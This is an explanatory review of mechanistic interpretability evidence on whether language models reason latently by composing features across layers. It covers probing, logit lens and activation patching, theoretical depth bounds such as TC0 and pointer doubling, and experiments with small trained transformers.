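# Does reasoning in language models come from combining features across layers? The mechanistic evidence

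## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). These models can answer questions that would take a person several steps. They often do so without writing down any of the steps, which researchers call latent reasoning. A popular explanation is that early layers compute intermediate results and later layers combine them to produce the answer.

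Researchers disagree about whether language models reason by combining features across layers. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Opening the Black Box*, read the literature as showing an internal chain of thought spread across the depth of the network. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and found no sign that the models use extra depth to combine more sub-results. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because people use "composition" for claims of very different strength and treat an intermediate result that is visible in the model as one the model uses.

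### What happens inside a transformer

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to the thousands in large models. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, and every layer adds something to it. Writing $h_l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$, the update is

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $a_l$ is the output of the layer's attention part, computed from $h_l$, and $m_l$ is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), computed from $h_l + a_l$. Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the model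 does one for each token it generates.

Attention consists of many heads working in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and copies over a weighted mix of what it reads there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a head computes where to read from separately from what to copy. This separation allows variable routing, which means moving a value to the operation that uses it, whatever the value is.

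Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. A feature is a direction in the stream that stands for a property or concept, such as "is in Texas". One layer can write a feature and another can read it twenty layers later. Within a forward pass, information never flows back to earlier layers, so if "Texas" first appears in layer 20, any step that needs it has to happen after that point.

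The equation doesn't settle whether layers actually do this. Unrolled, it makes the final stream a plain sum, the token's vector plus every layer's contribution:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

Ninety layers would produce such a sum whether each one pushes the output towards the answer independently or depends on the layer below.

Suppose a model is asked, "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" If it composes features across layers, early layers might write a Texas feature at the "Dallas" position. Attention heads at the end of the prompt would then copy that feature there, along with a "capital" feature from the beginning of the question. A later MLP would read both and write a direction that raises the logit of "Austin". The question has two hops, city to state and state to capital, and Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, is the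 bridge entity. The second hop could instead happen at the "Dallas" position, because "capital" comes earlier in the sentence and attention could carry it there. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a path of this general kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for a nearly identical prompt, alongside a more direct path.

### Three strengths of the claim

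The weak claim is that later layers build their features out of earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues give a clear, small example in a two-layer model with attention and no MLPs. At each position, a head in the first layer records which token came just before. A head in the second layer, which they call an induction head, uses this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In their experiments, induction heads appear only in models with at least two attention layers. The weak claim is hard to doubt for any deep model that works well, but it has little to do with reasoning. A model would satisfy it if, in a question about capitals, its early layers marked Dallas as a city and its later layers mapped that directly to Austin, without representing Texas.

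The middle claim is that the model computes intermediate answers and then uses them within one forward pass. The model has to represent Texas, and its answer "Austin" has to depend on that representation. The claim can hold for some questions and fail for others. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked at cases where a small Llama 3 model got both hops and the whole question right. They could clearly read the English antonym partway through the layers when the task was to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, but they found no trace of the director when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director.

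The strong claim is that a general step-by-step procedure runs across the layers and works on new content. Suppose a prompt states that Velm lies in the province of Tarn and that the capital of Tarn is Osk, and then asks for the capital of the province that contains Velm. No training text links Velm to Osk, so the model would have to carry "Tarn" from one fact to the other without any stored knowledge of Tarn. Csordás and colleagues point out that such a procedure should use more layers for problems with longer chains and run later steps in later layers. A model with a general way of joining facts should also be able to join any two facts it has. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the same small Llama model failed on the combined question in 20% to 100% of the cases where it got each hop right, depending on the task. This is some evidence against the strong claim, but not against the middle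 claim, which is only about how the model reaches its correct answers.

A mechanism can also be general without performing multi-step reasoning. Induction heads work on new content, even repeated sequences of completely random tokens, but they only copy.

### Other ways to get "Austin"

A correct answer has at least four other possible explanations, none of which requires the model to work out the state and then use it to find the capital within a single forward pass.

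The obvious alternative to composition is memorised association. Training text is full of sentences in which Dallas, Texas, capital and Austin appear close together, so a model could store a link from "capital" plus "Dallas" to "Austin". Such a link is a shortcut that gives the right answer without the intermediate step. A model can use both the shortcut and composition in the same forward pass, because both add to the logit for "Austin". Finding the shortcut therefore doesn't refute composition, and a model may not need composition even where experimenters find it.

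In parallel recall, "Dallas" brings up everything associated with it, including Texas, Houston and Austin, while "capital" brings up capital cities, and the model answers Austin because both words support it. Texas is then present in the hidden state but isn't used to produce the answer. This is probably the hardest alternative to distinguish from composition by reading hidden states, though timing helps a little. If the model derives Austin from Texas, Texas should appear first. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the final answer at the last token often becomes decodable as early as the bridge entities at the subject token, or earlier. This is evidence against a strict hop-by-hop order, but weaker evidence against composition in general, because the earliest layer at which a decoder succeeds depends on the decoder as well as the model. The two mechanisms can also mix, with recall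 supplying a few candidate cities and a step that depends on Texas choosing among them.

Iterative refinement is the view that successive layers make small corrections to one running prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer this way, taking the idea from 2017 work on iterative inference. The prediction might change from "some city" to "some city in Texas" to "Austin" without any layer using Texas as an input to a second step. Refinement rules out composition only if it describes every layer. Csordás and colleagues suggest that layers in the first half of the network may build on one another, while those in the second half refine the output.

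The last rival explanation is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. A model that writes "Dallas is in Texas" can then use that sentence as input, so it can do each hop in a separate forward pass. This is compatible with composition across layers, since a single written step may itself take several hops inside the layers. But a right answer at the end of a written chain doesn't show whether one forward pass could have produced it, so experiments on latent reasoning make the model answer immediately.

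### How researchers look for Texas

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from hidden states. For the running question, a researcher would save the residual stream at the city's position for a few hundred cities, label each with its state, train the probe on some cities and test it on the rest. High accuracy means the state can be decoded from that position. A probe can also score well by memorising word identities, so researchers use control tasks, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which give each word a random label and test how well the probe learns those labels. Even with controls, a probe can miss information that is present or seem to find information that is not. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, used prompts that differ in a single digit to show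 that a digit from the question is present in the model's hidden state at the last prompt token. An ordinary probe read that digit at most 52% of the time, even after 45,000 training questions. Every other token Merin varied also left a trace at that position, so a probe that seems to read a computed value, such as "Texas", may be reading only an input to the computation, such as "Dallas".

The logit lens needs no training. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020, and it treats a middle layer's hidden state as if it were the last layer's:

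$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_l]\,W_U$$

$W_U$ is the model's unembedding matrix, and the formula in effect sets the contributions of all remaining layers to zero. If "Texas" ranks near the top in the middle layers and "Austin" takes over later, that looks like two hops. But the lens is an approximation, and a poor one in some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens first applies a learned linear map and offset to each layer's state, fitted so that the readout matches the model's final output. It tracks the running prediction much better, but it may be less suited to finding a "Texas" that the model never outputs, because it is trained to predict "Austin". *PatchLens* (2026) describes another limit of the basic lens, which is that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked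 token and may rely on information that never shows up as one.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another input and observes how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. For example, a researcher runs the model on the Oakland version of the question and saves its internal states, then runs it on the Dallas version with one state overwritten by its saved counterpart. The researcher checks whether the answer moves from Austin towards Sacramento, and repeats the test for every layer and position of interest. Patching a state from a working run into a broken one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while the reverse patch tests whether the state it replaces is necessary. The two tests can disagree because networks contain backup components that compensate when others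 fail, which makes a part that normally matters look less important than it is. The result also holds only for the prompts tested and only for what differs between them. A Dallas–Oakland patch can't locate the components that make the answer a capital, since both prompts use them.

Patching the Dallas position in very early layers effectively changes the question, so an answer of "Sacramento" is not evidence for the claim. Patching in Houston is a useful control, because the answer should stay "Austin" if later steps take only the state from that position. Injecting a California feature may also trigger the ordinary lookup from a state to its capital, even in a model that had been answering through a direct Dallas–Austin link. A successful swap is therefore more convincing if removing the Texas feature without replacing it also weakens "Austin".

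### Four grades of evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability results using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its rungs are association, intervention, and counterfactuals about what would have happened on one particular input. They hold that evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the next. Claims about composition can be sorted on a similar scale with four grades: possible, decodable, causally used, and general.

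A mechanism is *possible* if some transformer could carry it out. Proofs and hand-built constructions establish this. For two hops the construction is easy, because one MLP can store a table from cities to states and a later MLP can store a table from states to capitals. Experiments with small models trained on artificial tasks show that training can find such a solution, at least when the data favor it. These results don't show what a pretrained model does when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Decoding Texas from such a model's hidden states would support a stronger claim than possibility.

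An intermediate result is *decodable* if a probe or lens recovers it better than the controls do. Decodability is an association, and a decodable result may have little effect on the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down a probe for truthfulness in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into component features. Deleting features that were important to the probe but had little effect on the model's output flipped 6% of its true/false answers, while deleting features important to both flipped 13% to 27%. To show that the model uses an intermediate result, an intervention aimed at that result must change the answer to the one the hypothesis predicts, while matched interventions on random directions leave the answer unchanged.

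Merin tested *causal use* with a task very close to the Dallas question. The task was to have Qwen2.5-7B give the capital of the country containing a given city, without the prompt naming the country. At the prompt's last token, a simple readout recovered the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on, yet replacing the entire state there changed nothing through layer 20. At the city's own token, Merin replaced only the directions that encode the country, after removing whatever merely copied the city's name. The answer switched to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. Within the same forward pass, the model was therefore using the country information at the city's token but not at the last token, and a probe could not have shown this difference. Some philosophers make such use part of the concept of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses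 Harding's criterion that the system must use the information to perform the task.

A model can use information that probes fail to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers trained to count objects, patching middle-layer states flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little of the count from those states. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence against a claim.

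The middle claim requires evidence that the model causally uses the bridge entity itself. The strong claim requires evidence that the procedure is *general*, and testing more cities is not enough to show that. The same mechanism has to work on content the model can't have memorised, on facts in a different order, and on longer chains. Reordering the facts can be a hard test. Pan and colleagues describe models that solved arithmetic problems with a fixed layout but whose performance collapsed when the premises were shuffled. For the invented provinces, convincing evidence would be that the model answers "Osk" at once, and that replacing its internal representation of Tarn with that of another province in the prompt changes the answer to the capital the prompt gives for that province. Correct answers alone would not reveal the mechanism, and a swap that works only for famous places could depend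 on stored facts about each of them.

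## Theory: what a fixed number of layers can compute

Some proofs about transformers construct weights that compute a particular function, and others show that no weights can compute it. Both kinds concern what the architecture allows, so a construction is evidence only that a mechanism is possible. They are still relevant to the Dallas question because they show what composition across layers could look like, which need not be one hop per layer.

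### The TC0 bound

The best-known limit comes from comparing transformers with circuits. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$. The circuits can use NOT gates, as well as AND, OR and threshold gates with any number of inputs. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value. All the gates at one level can work at the same time, so with enough processors the running time doesn't grow with the length of the input.

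William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that fixed-depth transformers can't compute anything outside TC0 if their numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits. Roughly, an attention layer multiplies, exponentiates and adds numbers from all positions in parallel, and a threshold circuit of fixed depth can do the same. A circuit for a fixed number of layers therefore also has fixed depth. The limit comes from the same parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at scale. Higher precision doesn't help much, because *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice.

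Two problems that probably lie outside TC0 are tracking a state through an arbitrarily long series of updates and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. This is unproven because nobody has shown that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class that contains the hardest state-tracking problems of this kind. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes strong lower bounds against TC0 as a central open problem. Anthropic's November 2026 proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, concerns polynomials built from additions and multiplications and leaves the question about TC0 open.

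The bound doesn't prevent a model from answering the Dallas question. It applies when inputs grow without limit while depth stays fixed, and *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (2026) notes that following one, two or three hops through a graph is within TC0. The bound matters only if the number of hops grows with the input.

### Eight pointers in three rounds

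Suppose a prompt lists the links A→B, B→C and so on up to H→I, and the model must find the letter eight hops from A. The obvious method is to follow one link per layer. At the end of the prompt, a head in layer 1 looks up A's link and copies B, a head in layer 2 looks up B's link and copies C, and so on until a head in layer 8 copies I.

Pointer doubling also computes at the positions that hold the links. Each position stores where its link leads, and in every round it replaces that destination with the one stored at the position it currently points to. A starts out pointing to B, and B points to C, so after round 1 A points to C. In the same round, C's destination changes from D to E, so in round 2 A copies E, which is four hops away. By the end of round 2, E's destination is I, which A copies in round 3.

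| Entry | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | C | E | I |
| B | C | D | F | – |
| C | D | E | G | – |
| D | E | F | H | – |
| E | F | G | I | – |
| F | G | H | – | – |
| G | H | I | – | – |
| H | I | – | – | – |

A dash means the chain has ended. Each round takes one attention layer, and one more lookup brings I from A's entry to the end of the prompt, so the total is four layers instead of eight. Sixty-four hops would take seven layers.

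Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for a transformer to follow a chain of $k$ induction-head lookups, or hops, in text. Each hop finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token that followed it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to a "b", and that "b" leads to "c". The transformer needs only one head per layer and a width that doesn't grow with the input. Its first two layers find the first hop from every position, and each later layer doubles the number of hops covered, so five layers are enough for eight hops.

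Composition therefore doesn't need one layer per hop. In the doubling solution, A's entry never holds D, F, G or H, and the model works out the last four hops in the same layers as the first four. A researcher looking for B, C, D and E in successive layers at one position wouldn't find that sequence, although every link contributes to the answer. An eight-hop question needs only two more layers than a two-hop question. Csordás and colleagues' prediction that longer chains should use more layers still holds, but the difference could be hard to see in a model with 80 layers. So neither the order in which results appear nor the number of layers used is enough on its own to show whether a model composes.

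Doubling probably helps less with memorised facts, because it needs every link to be present at some position in the prompt. In the Dallas question, the link from Texas to Austin is stored in the model's weights, so the model still has to identify Texas before it can retrieve Austin.

The order of the links in the prompt also matters, because nearly all language models are decoders, in which a position can read only itself and earlier positions. A's entry can therefore use C's only if C's link comes earlier in the text. Sanford and colleagues' task guarantees this because every hop goes backwards. If the links run forwards from A to I, a model can merge them in reverse, with each entry storing where the chain came from. Shuffling the list blocks some of these merges.

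Attention can double the number of hops with each added layer because it updates every position at once. Sanford and colleagues also proved that recurrent networks, which read the input one token at a time, need $k$ layers for $k$ hops unless they are very wide. Their result covers state-space models such as Mamba. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) gives a construction for such models that composes $K$ functions in $K+1$ layers, one function after another. Attention's advantage also depends on how much information it can carry. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) uses an abstract model that caps this information at a constant, and in that model the number of hops grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

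### Shallow solutions to sequential problems

The same method works on problems that look even more sequential, such as tracking a ball under one of three cups through eight swaps. Each swap is a rule that maps every possible position of the ball to its position after the swap, and two rules applied in a row make another rule. A model can merge the swaps into pairs, the pairs into fours, and the fours into a single rule for all eight, so it doesn't need to represent where the ball was after the third swap.

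Liu and colleagues used this idea in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023) to show that transformers of logarithmic depth can simulate finite automata, machines with a fixed set of states that update their state with each symbol they read. A "shortcut" here is a complete but shallow computation, not a memorised association such as Dallas with Austin. But the construction differs considerably from a real transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal point out in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that it needs special position encodings and different weights for each input length, and that it omits residual connections.

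Merrill and Sabharwal got rid of all three requirements. Their transformer has a block of layers that repeats about $\log_2 n$ times, and a single set of weights handles inputs of any length. With separate weights for each layer, as in ordinary models, $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough to simulate an automaton on $n$ symbols. By that formula a 32-layer model can handle 64 symbols and an 80-layer model about 262,000. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it doesn't round the logarithm up.)

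Merrill and Sabharwal also show how to decide whether two points in a graph are connected, using roughly $2\log_2 n$ layers for $n$ points. The method is again doubling. A path of length up to $2^{\ell+1}$ exists from $i$ to $j$ if, for some $m$, paths of length up to $2^\ell$ run from $i$ to $m$ and from $m$ to $j$. Thirty-two layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion, which they call practically unbounded. In practice the limit would be the padding, because the construction needs $n^3$ blank tokens, which is about two million for 128 points and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion. It also needs some heads that can read later positions, which a decoder doesn't have.

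These results contradict the claim in *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* that $k$-hop reachability requires a number of layers proportional to $k$. The paper's argument supports only the conclusion that depth must grow with $k$, and logarithmic growth is enough.

### Lower bounds on composing functions

If doubling were always available, a decoder could compose $L$ functions in about $\log L$ layers. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, found a task where it isn't. The prompt lists functions $z_L, \dots, z_1$ as tables, then a starting value $z_0$, then a query $w$ with several parts. The model has to compute

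$$i_1 = z_1(z_0), \qquad i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell, i_\ell)$$

and output $i_L$. Every function after the first needs its own part of the query as well as the previous result. Since the query comes last, and earlier positions in a decoder can't read it, the positions that hold the tables have no way of knowing which entries to join. An $L$-layer decoder fails at this unless its width grows as a power of the prompt length, while $L+1$ layers succeed with a very small model. An encoder, where every position can read every other, needs only about $\log L$ layers.

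The proof treats the blocks of the prompt as players in a line. Each layer is a round in which players with earlier text send short messages to players with later text. The number of heads, their dimension and the precision limit the length of the messages. Round by round, the proof finds a large set of tables that all produce the same messages. After $L$ rounds, this set still contains two tables that require different answers, so the last player can't tell them apart.

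This was the first lower bound for multi-layer decoders that doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture, but its assumptions keep it far from real models. It applies when

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ their dimension, $p$ the number of bits per number and $n$ the prompt length. For two layers the exponent is 1/256. Even if the product $Hdp$ were only 2, the prompt would have to be $2^{256}$ tokens long before the theorem said anything. It is a result about how depth and width trade off as prompts grow without limit, and it doesn't show that any existing model must fail on any prompt that someone could type.

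Other lower bounds depend on different conditions. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer can't reliably compose two functions, but only for domains larger than the layer's parameters. Sanford and colleagues show that doubling is close to the best possible for their task, since a transformer of limited width needs depth proportional to $\log k$. They assume a standard conjecture in parallel computing that telling one large cycle from two half-sized ones takes a logarithmic number of communication rounds. A theorem by Yao and colleagues, restated in *AgentVidBench* (2026), shows that a fixed-depth model can't follow arbitrarily long chains of relations in one forward pass. It assumes that attention is independent of the query, which isn't true of ordinary attention.

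### From a construction to a trained model

Sanford and colleagues also tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers with two to six layers on their lookup task, with up to 16 hops and strings of 100 tokens. Four layers were enough for about 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, as the construction predicts. Attention patterns in the trained models also matched the intermediate lookups that doubling would need. This is good evidence that training can find something like doubling, though an intervention would be stronger evidence than matching attention patterns.

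Merrill and Sabharwal tested their theory on a harder state-tracking task, in which the model reads a series of rearrangements of five objects and gives the combined rearrangement after each one. They trained models with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and recorded the longest prefix each depth could handle with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 extra layers, close to the 4 required by their theoretical construction. Widening a six-layer model helped far less, and the width needed grew exponentially with length. The fit is close (depth explained 93% of the variance), but a matching growth rate doesn't identify the algorithm the models use. The fit also uses only the best training run at each depth, so typical runs may do worse.

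Proofs that training will succeed are much rarer. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) give one in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, and all of the paper's theory is checked in the proof language Lean. Their models search a graph by writing out one node at a time and backing up at dead ends. They show by construction that $k$ layers can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ hops ahead before choosing the next node, for any $k$ of at least 3, so ten layers could look 129 hops ahead. But their proof that gradient-based training learns to search covers only two-layer models, and it needs training data arranged so that no node has a special role.

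Pretrained language models are even further from the theory, because they learned from ordinary text rather than millions of examples of one task. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls connecting these theorems to real trained models a central challenge. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) attempted this with stories in which a model has to combine a chain of family relations. They found limited evidence that pretrained models used more layers for longer chains. The evidence was clearer after they finetuned models on the stories, and strongest when they let the finetuning damage the models' general language ability.

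## Small transformers trained on controlled tasks

Small transformers trained from scratch on one artificial task are a middle case between hand-built constructions and pretrained language models. Researchers generate the data themselves, so they know what the model could have memorised, and the model is small enough for them to intervene at every layer and position.

### Following a variable through a program

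Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 17-line programs. Each of the first 16 lines sets a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the last line asks for one variable's value. Finding it takes one to four hops. For example, z takes three hops to find in a program that contains "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q". The other lines are distractors, some of which branch off from the chain the model must follow. Because the programs are random, "b" has no usual value for the model to store, so the model needs either variable routing or a shortcut based on where the answer tends to be.

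For the first 800 training steps, the transformer got about 12% of programs right, having learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model had learned the shortcut of answering with the digit on line 1 or line 2. The program generator favoured long chains, which usually have to start near the top, so the shortcut worked better on programs with several hops than on programs with one. From the scores alone, this could be mistaken for skill at following long chains. A second jump took accuracy to 99%, and by the end of training it was above 99.9% on unseen programs, regardless of where the answer was or how many hops it took.

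Wu and colleagues used activation patching to find out how the final model does this. The replacement states came from a copy of each program with a different digit at the start of the chain, so a successful patch made the model output the new digit. In the example above, the value moves from the "8" to the "b" on the right of "q = b", then to the "q" on the right of "z = q", then to the "z" in the query, and finally to the colon after it, where the model answers. The first transfer happens around layers 6 and 7 and the second around layers 7 and 8, and the value is at the query variable by layer 10. Because the query comes last, tokens in the assignment lines can't attend to it, so the model resolves the assignments without any information about which variable it will have to report.

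The same test on single attention heads shows which ones move the value. Head 5 in layer 6 (written 6.5) is mainly responsible for the first hop, and 7.7 also contributes. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 handle the second and third hops, and three heads in layer 11 move the value to the final position. Head 8.3 contributes to both the second and third hops, so the model doesn't have a wholly separate component for each hop.

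Wu and colleagues also found that the model represents values and variable names separately, as it would need to do to route a value regardless of what the value is. They used classifiers to find 10 directions in the residual stream that predict the digit and 26 that predict the variable's name. When they swapped only those directions between two programs, the answer changed as predicted in 92% of cases for digits and 87% for names.

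The line-1 shortcut never went away, although the line-2 shortcut faded. If a program needs several hops and its answer is on line 1, the first layer of the final model still copies that digit straight to the last position. Throughout the later phases of training, replacing the state at that position before layer 2 changed the answer more than 80% of the time in programs with the answer on line 1. The model uses the general mechanism only when the shortcut would give the wrong digit. It can therefore solve two programs with the same number of hops in different ways, and a researcher who tested only programs with early answers would conclude that the model doesn't follow chains at all.

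In the longest chains, four-hop programs, the patching signal disappears after the second hop, even though the model answers almost perfectly. The model may store the value in several places, so that replacing any one has little effect, but the experiment doesn't settle this. Because the test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, they show that the mechanism works on new programs of a familiar kind, but not that it would work on five hops.

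### Climbing a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found that their model works backwards from the goal, whereas in Wu and colleagues' model the value moves forwards from the start of the chain. Each prompt lists the edges of a random binary tree with 16 nodes, then names a leaf as the goal and gives the root. The model must write the path from root to goal, one node at a time. It has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees with edges listed in shuffled order, the model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

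The hard part is choosing a branch at a fork, because the model has to commit to a node before it has written anything that shows where the branch leads. It solves this by starting at the goal and climbing, which computer scientists call backward chaining:

- In layer 1, the head copies each edge's parent node to the position of its child, so that one position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt.
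- In layer 2, the head at the last position finds the edge whose child is the goal and copies the parent.
- In layer 3, it finds the parent's own parent, and each later layer climbs one more level.

A model with $L$ layers can climb $L-1$ edges, so this six-layer model can climb five. When it reaches the node just below the current one, that node is its next step.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. If the account is right, the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal and nothing else that matters. Its output should then be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has the same node in that place. The researchers made such replacements and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

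$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

The $L$ terms are the test losses of the altered model, uniform guessing and the intact model. The result was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges.

When a path is too long for one climb to cover, the model runs several climbs in parallel and stores the results at positions whose own content it doesn't need, such as commas. If one position holds the path from A down to B and another holds the path from B down to the goal, a later layer can join them. To check that the model uses these stored pieces, the researchers replaced them after layer 4 with pieces from other trees. This made no difference for paths of up to four edges and very little for five, but had a large effect on longer ones.

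As a fallback, the model's last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own, since a leaf that isn't the goal is always a dead end. This is a good guess in a 16-node tree, where a long path leaves few nodes for side branches.

So this model gains about one step per layer, plus whatever it can merge from parallel climbs. That is much less than the doubling in Ma and Sojoudi's construction for graph search. The order of the prompt may explain part of the difference. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. In that order, the position that holds an edge can't attend to the edge above it, which comes later, so upward doubling can't happen at the edge positions. The five-edge limit describes this model's algorithm and doesn't establish a limit for six-layer transformers in general.

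### Getting a model to take one step per layer

Transformers don't always learn a step-by-step solution on their own. In a 2026 blog post, a researcher who needed a model that composes one element per layer described how hard it was to train one.

The researcher first tried chains such as "a = +1; b = −a; e = +b", which the model solved by counting minus signs, a method that needs only one layer. The researcher then switched to $D_3$, the group of six rotations and reflections that map an equilateral triangle onto itself. Counting doesn't work here because swapping the order of a rotation and a reflection changes the result. The model had to combine a sequence of six of these operations. Working from left to right, it would need only one table of $6 \times 6 = 36$ entries, reused at each step, while memorising the answer to every sequence would take $6^6 = 46{,}656$ entries.

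Ordinary transformers never learned the left-to-right method when the researcher trained them in the usual way, by scoring their prediction of every token. Scoring only the final answer helped, since it leaves the earlier positions free to hold partial results. With this change, models that share weights between layers usually learned the method. Ordinary transformers also needed training sequences weighted by the square of their length, and they had to reach 100% accuracy with answer-only scoring before returning to the usual scoring. Even then, success varied from run to run.

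The post compares two eight-layer models of the same size, one with the answer-only phase and one without. Both answer almost perfectly. In the model with the extra phase, the logit lens shows the successive partial results emerging at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5, or roughly one step per layer, though the second result is barely above chance. In the other model, no partial result rises above chance, and the answer begins to emerge at layer 3, too early for a left-to-right calculation. The researcher then zeroed the residual stream at each position from the layer where its partial result should be ready. This ruined the first model's accuracy at most positions but left the second model's intact. Zeroing the stream only after that layer harmed neither model.

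The post concludes that the second model memorised the big table. That may be right, but the model could instead have merged the operations in pairs, which would take only three rounds for six elements, and a test for left-to-right results could miss this. The comparison does show that two models with the same architecture, task and accuracy can differ in whether they compute the left-to-right partial results. Here the difference came from which tokens the training scored. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one task and a few unreliable runs. Still, the left-to-right method failed to appear when training scored every token, as pretraining normally does.

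### Combining two facts from memory

All these tasks pose a different problem from the Dallas question, because the prompt supplies every link, whereas a model answering the Dallas question has to retrieve both links from its weights.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied it with an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 facts of the form "(Dallas, state) → Texas", which makes 40,000 facts. A two-hop question gives an entity and two relations, such as "(Dallas, state, capital)", and an eight-layer model has to answer at once. The model learns all 40,000 facts singly. It also trains on many two-hop questions, but these use only 95% of the facts. It's convenient to call those facts practised and the remaining 5% isolated. (The papers call them in-distribution and out-of-distribution.)

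After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted more than 99% of its training data by memorising the answers, but it had never got more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions right. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, or more than a thousand passes through the data, and accuracy on new combinations of practised facts rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. On combinations of isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

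The circuit behind the late success closely resembles the standard account of composition. By layer 5, the position of the first relation holds the bridge entity (Texas), while the position of the second relation still holds "capital". The upper layers use both to retrieve Austin. Wang and colleagues established this with activation patching.

They also watched the circuit form. Using the logit lens, they could read the bridge entity at layer 5 from the start of grokking, when that state had very little influence on the answer. Its influence then grew along with accuracy on new questions. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, measured the same gap in a similar model. During the memorisation phase they could decode the bridge entity of practised facts 92% of the time, but transplanting it into another question almost never worked. By their strict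 criterion, putting California into the Dallas question had to make the model answer Sacramento. The model met that criterion only after it had begun to generalise. This is the clearest case so far of an intermediate result that is decodable long before the model uses it.

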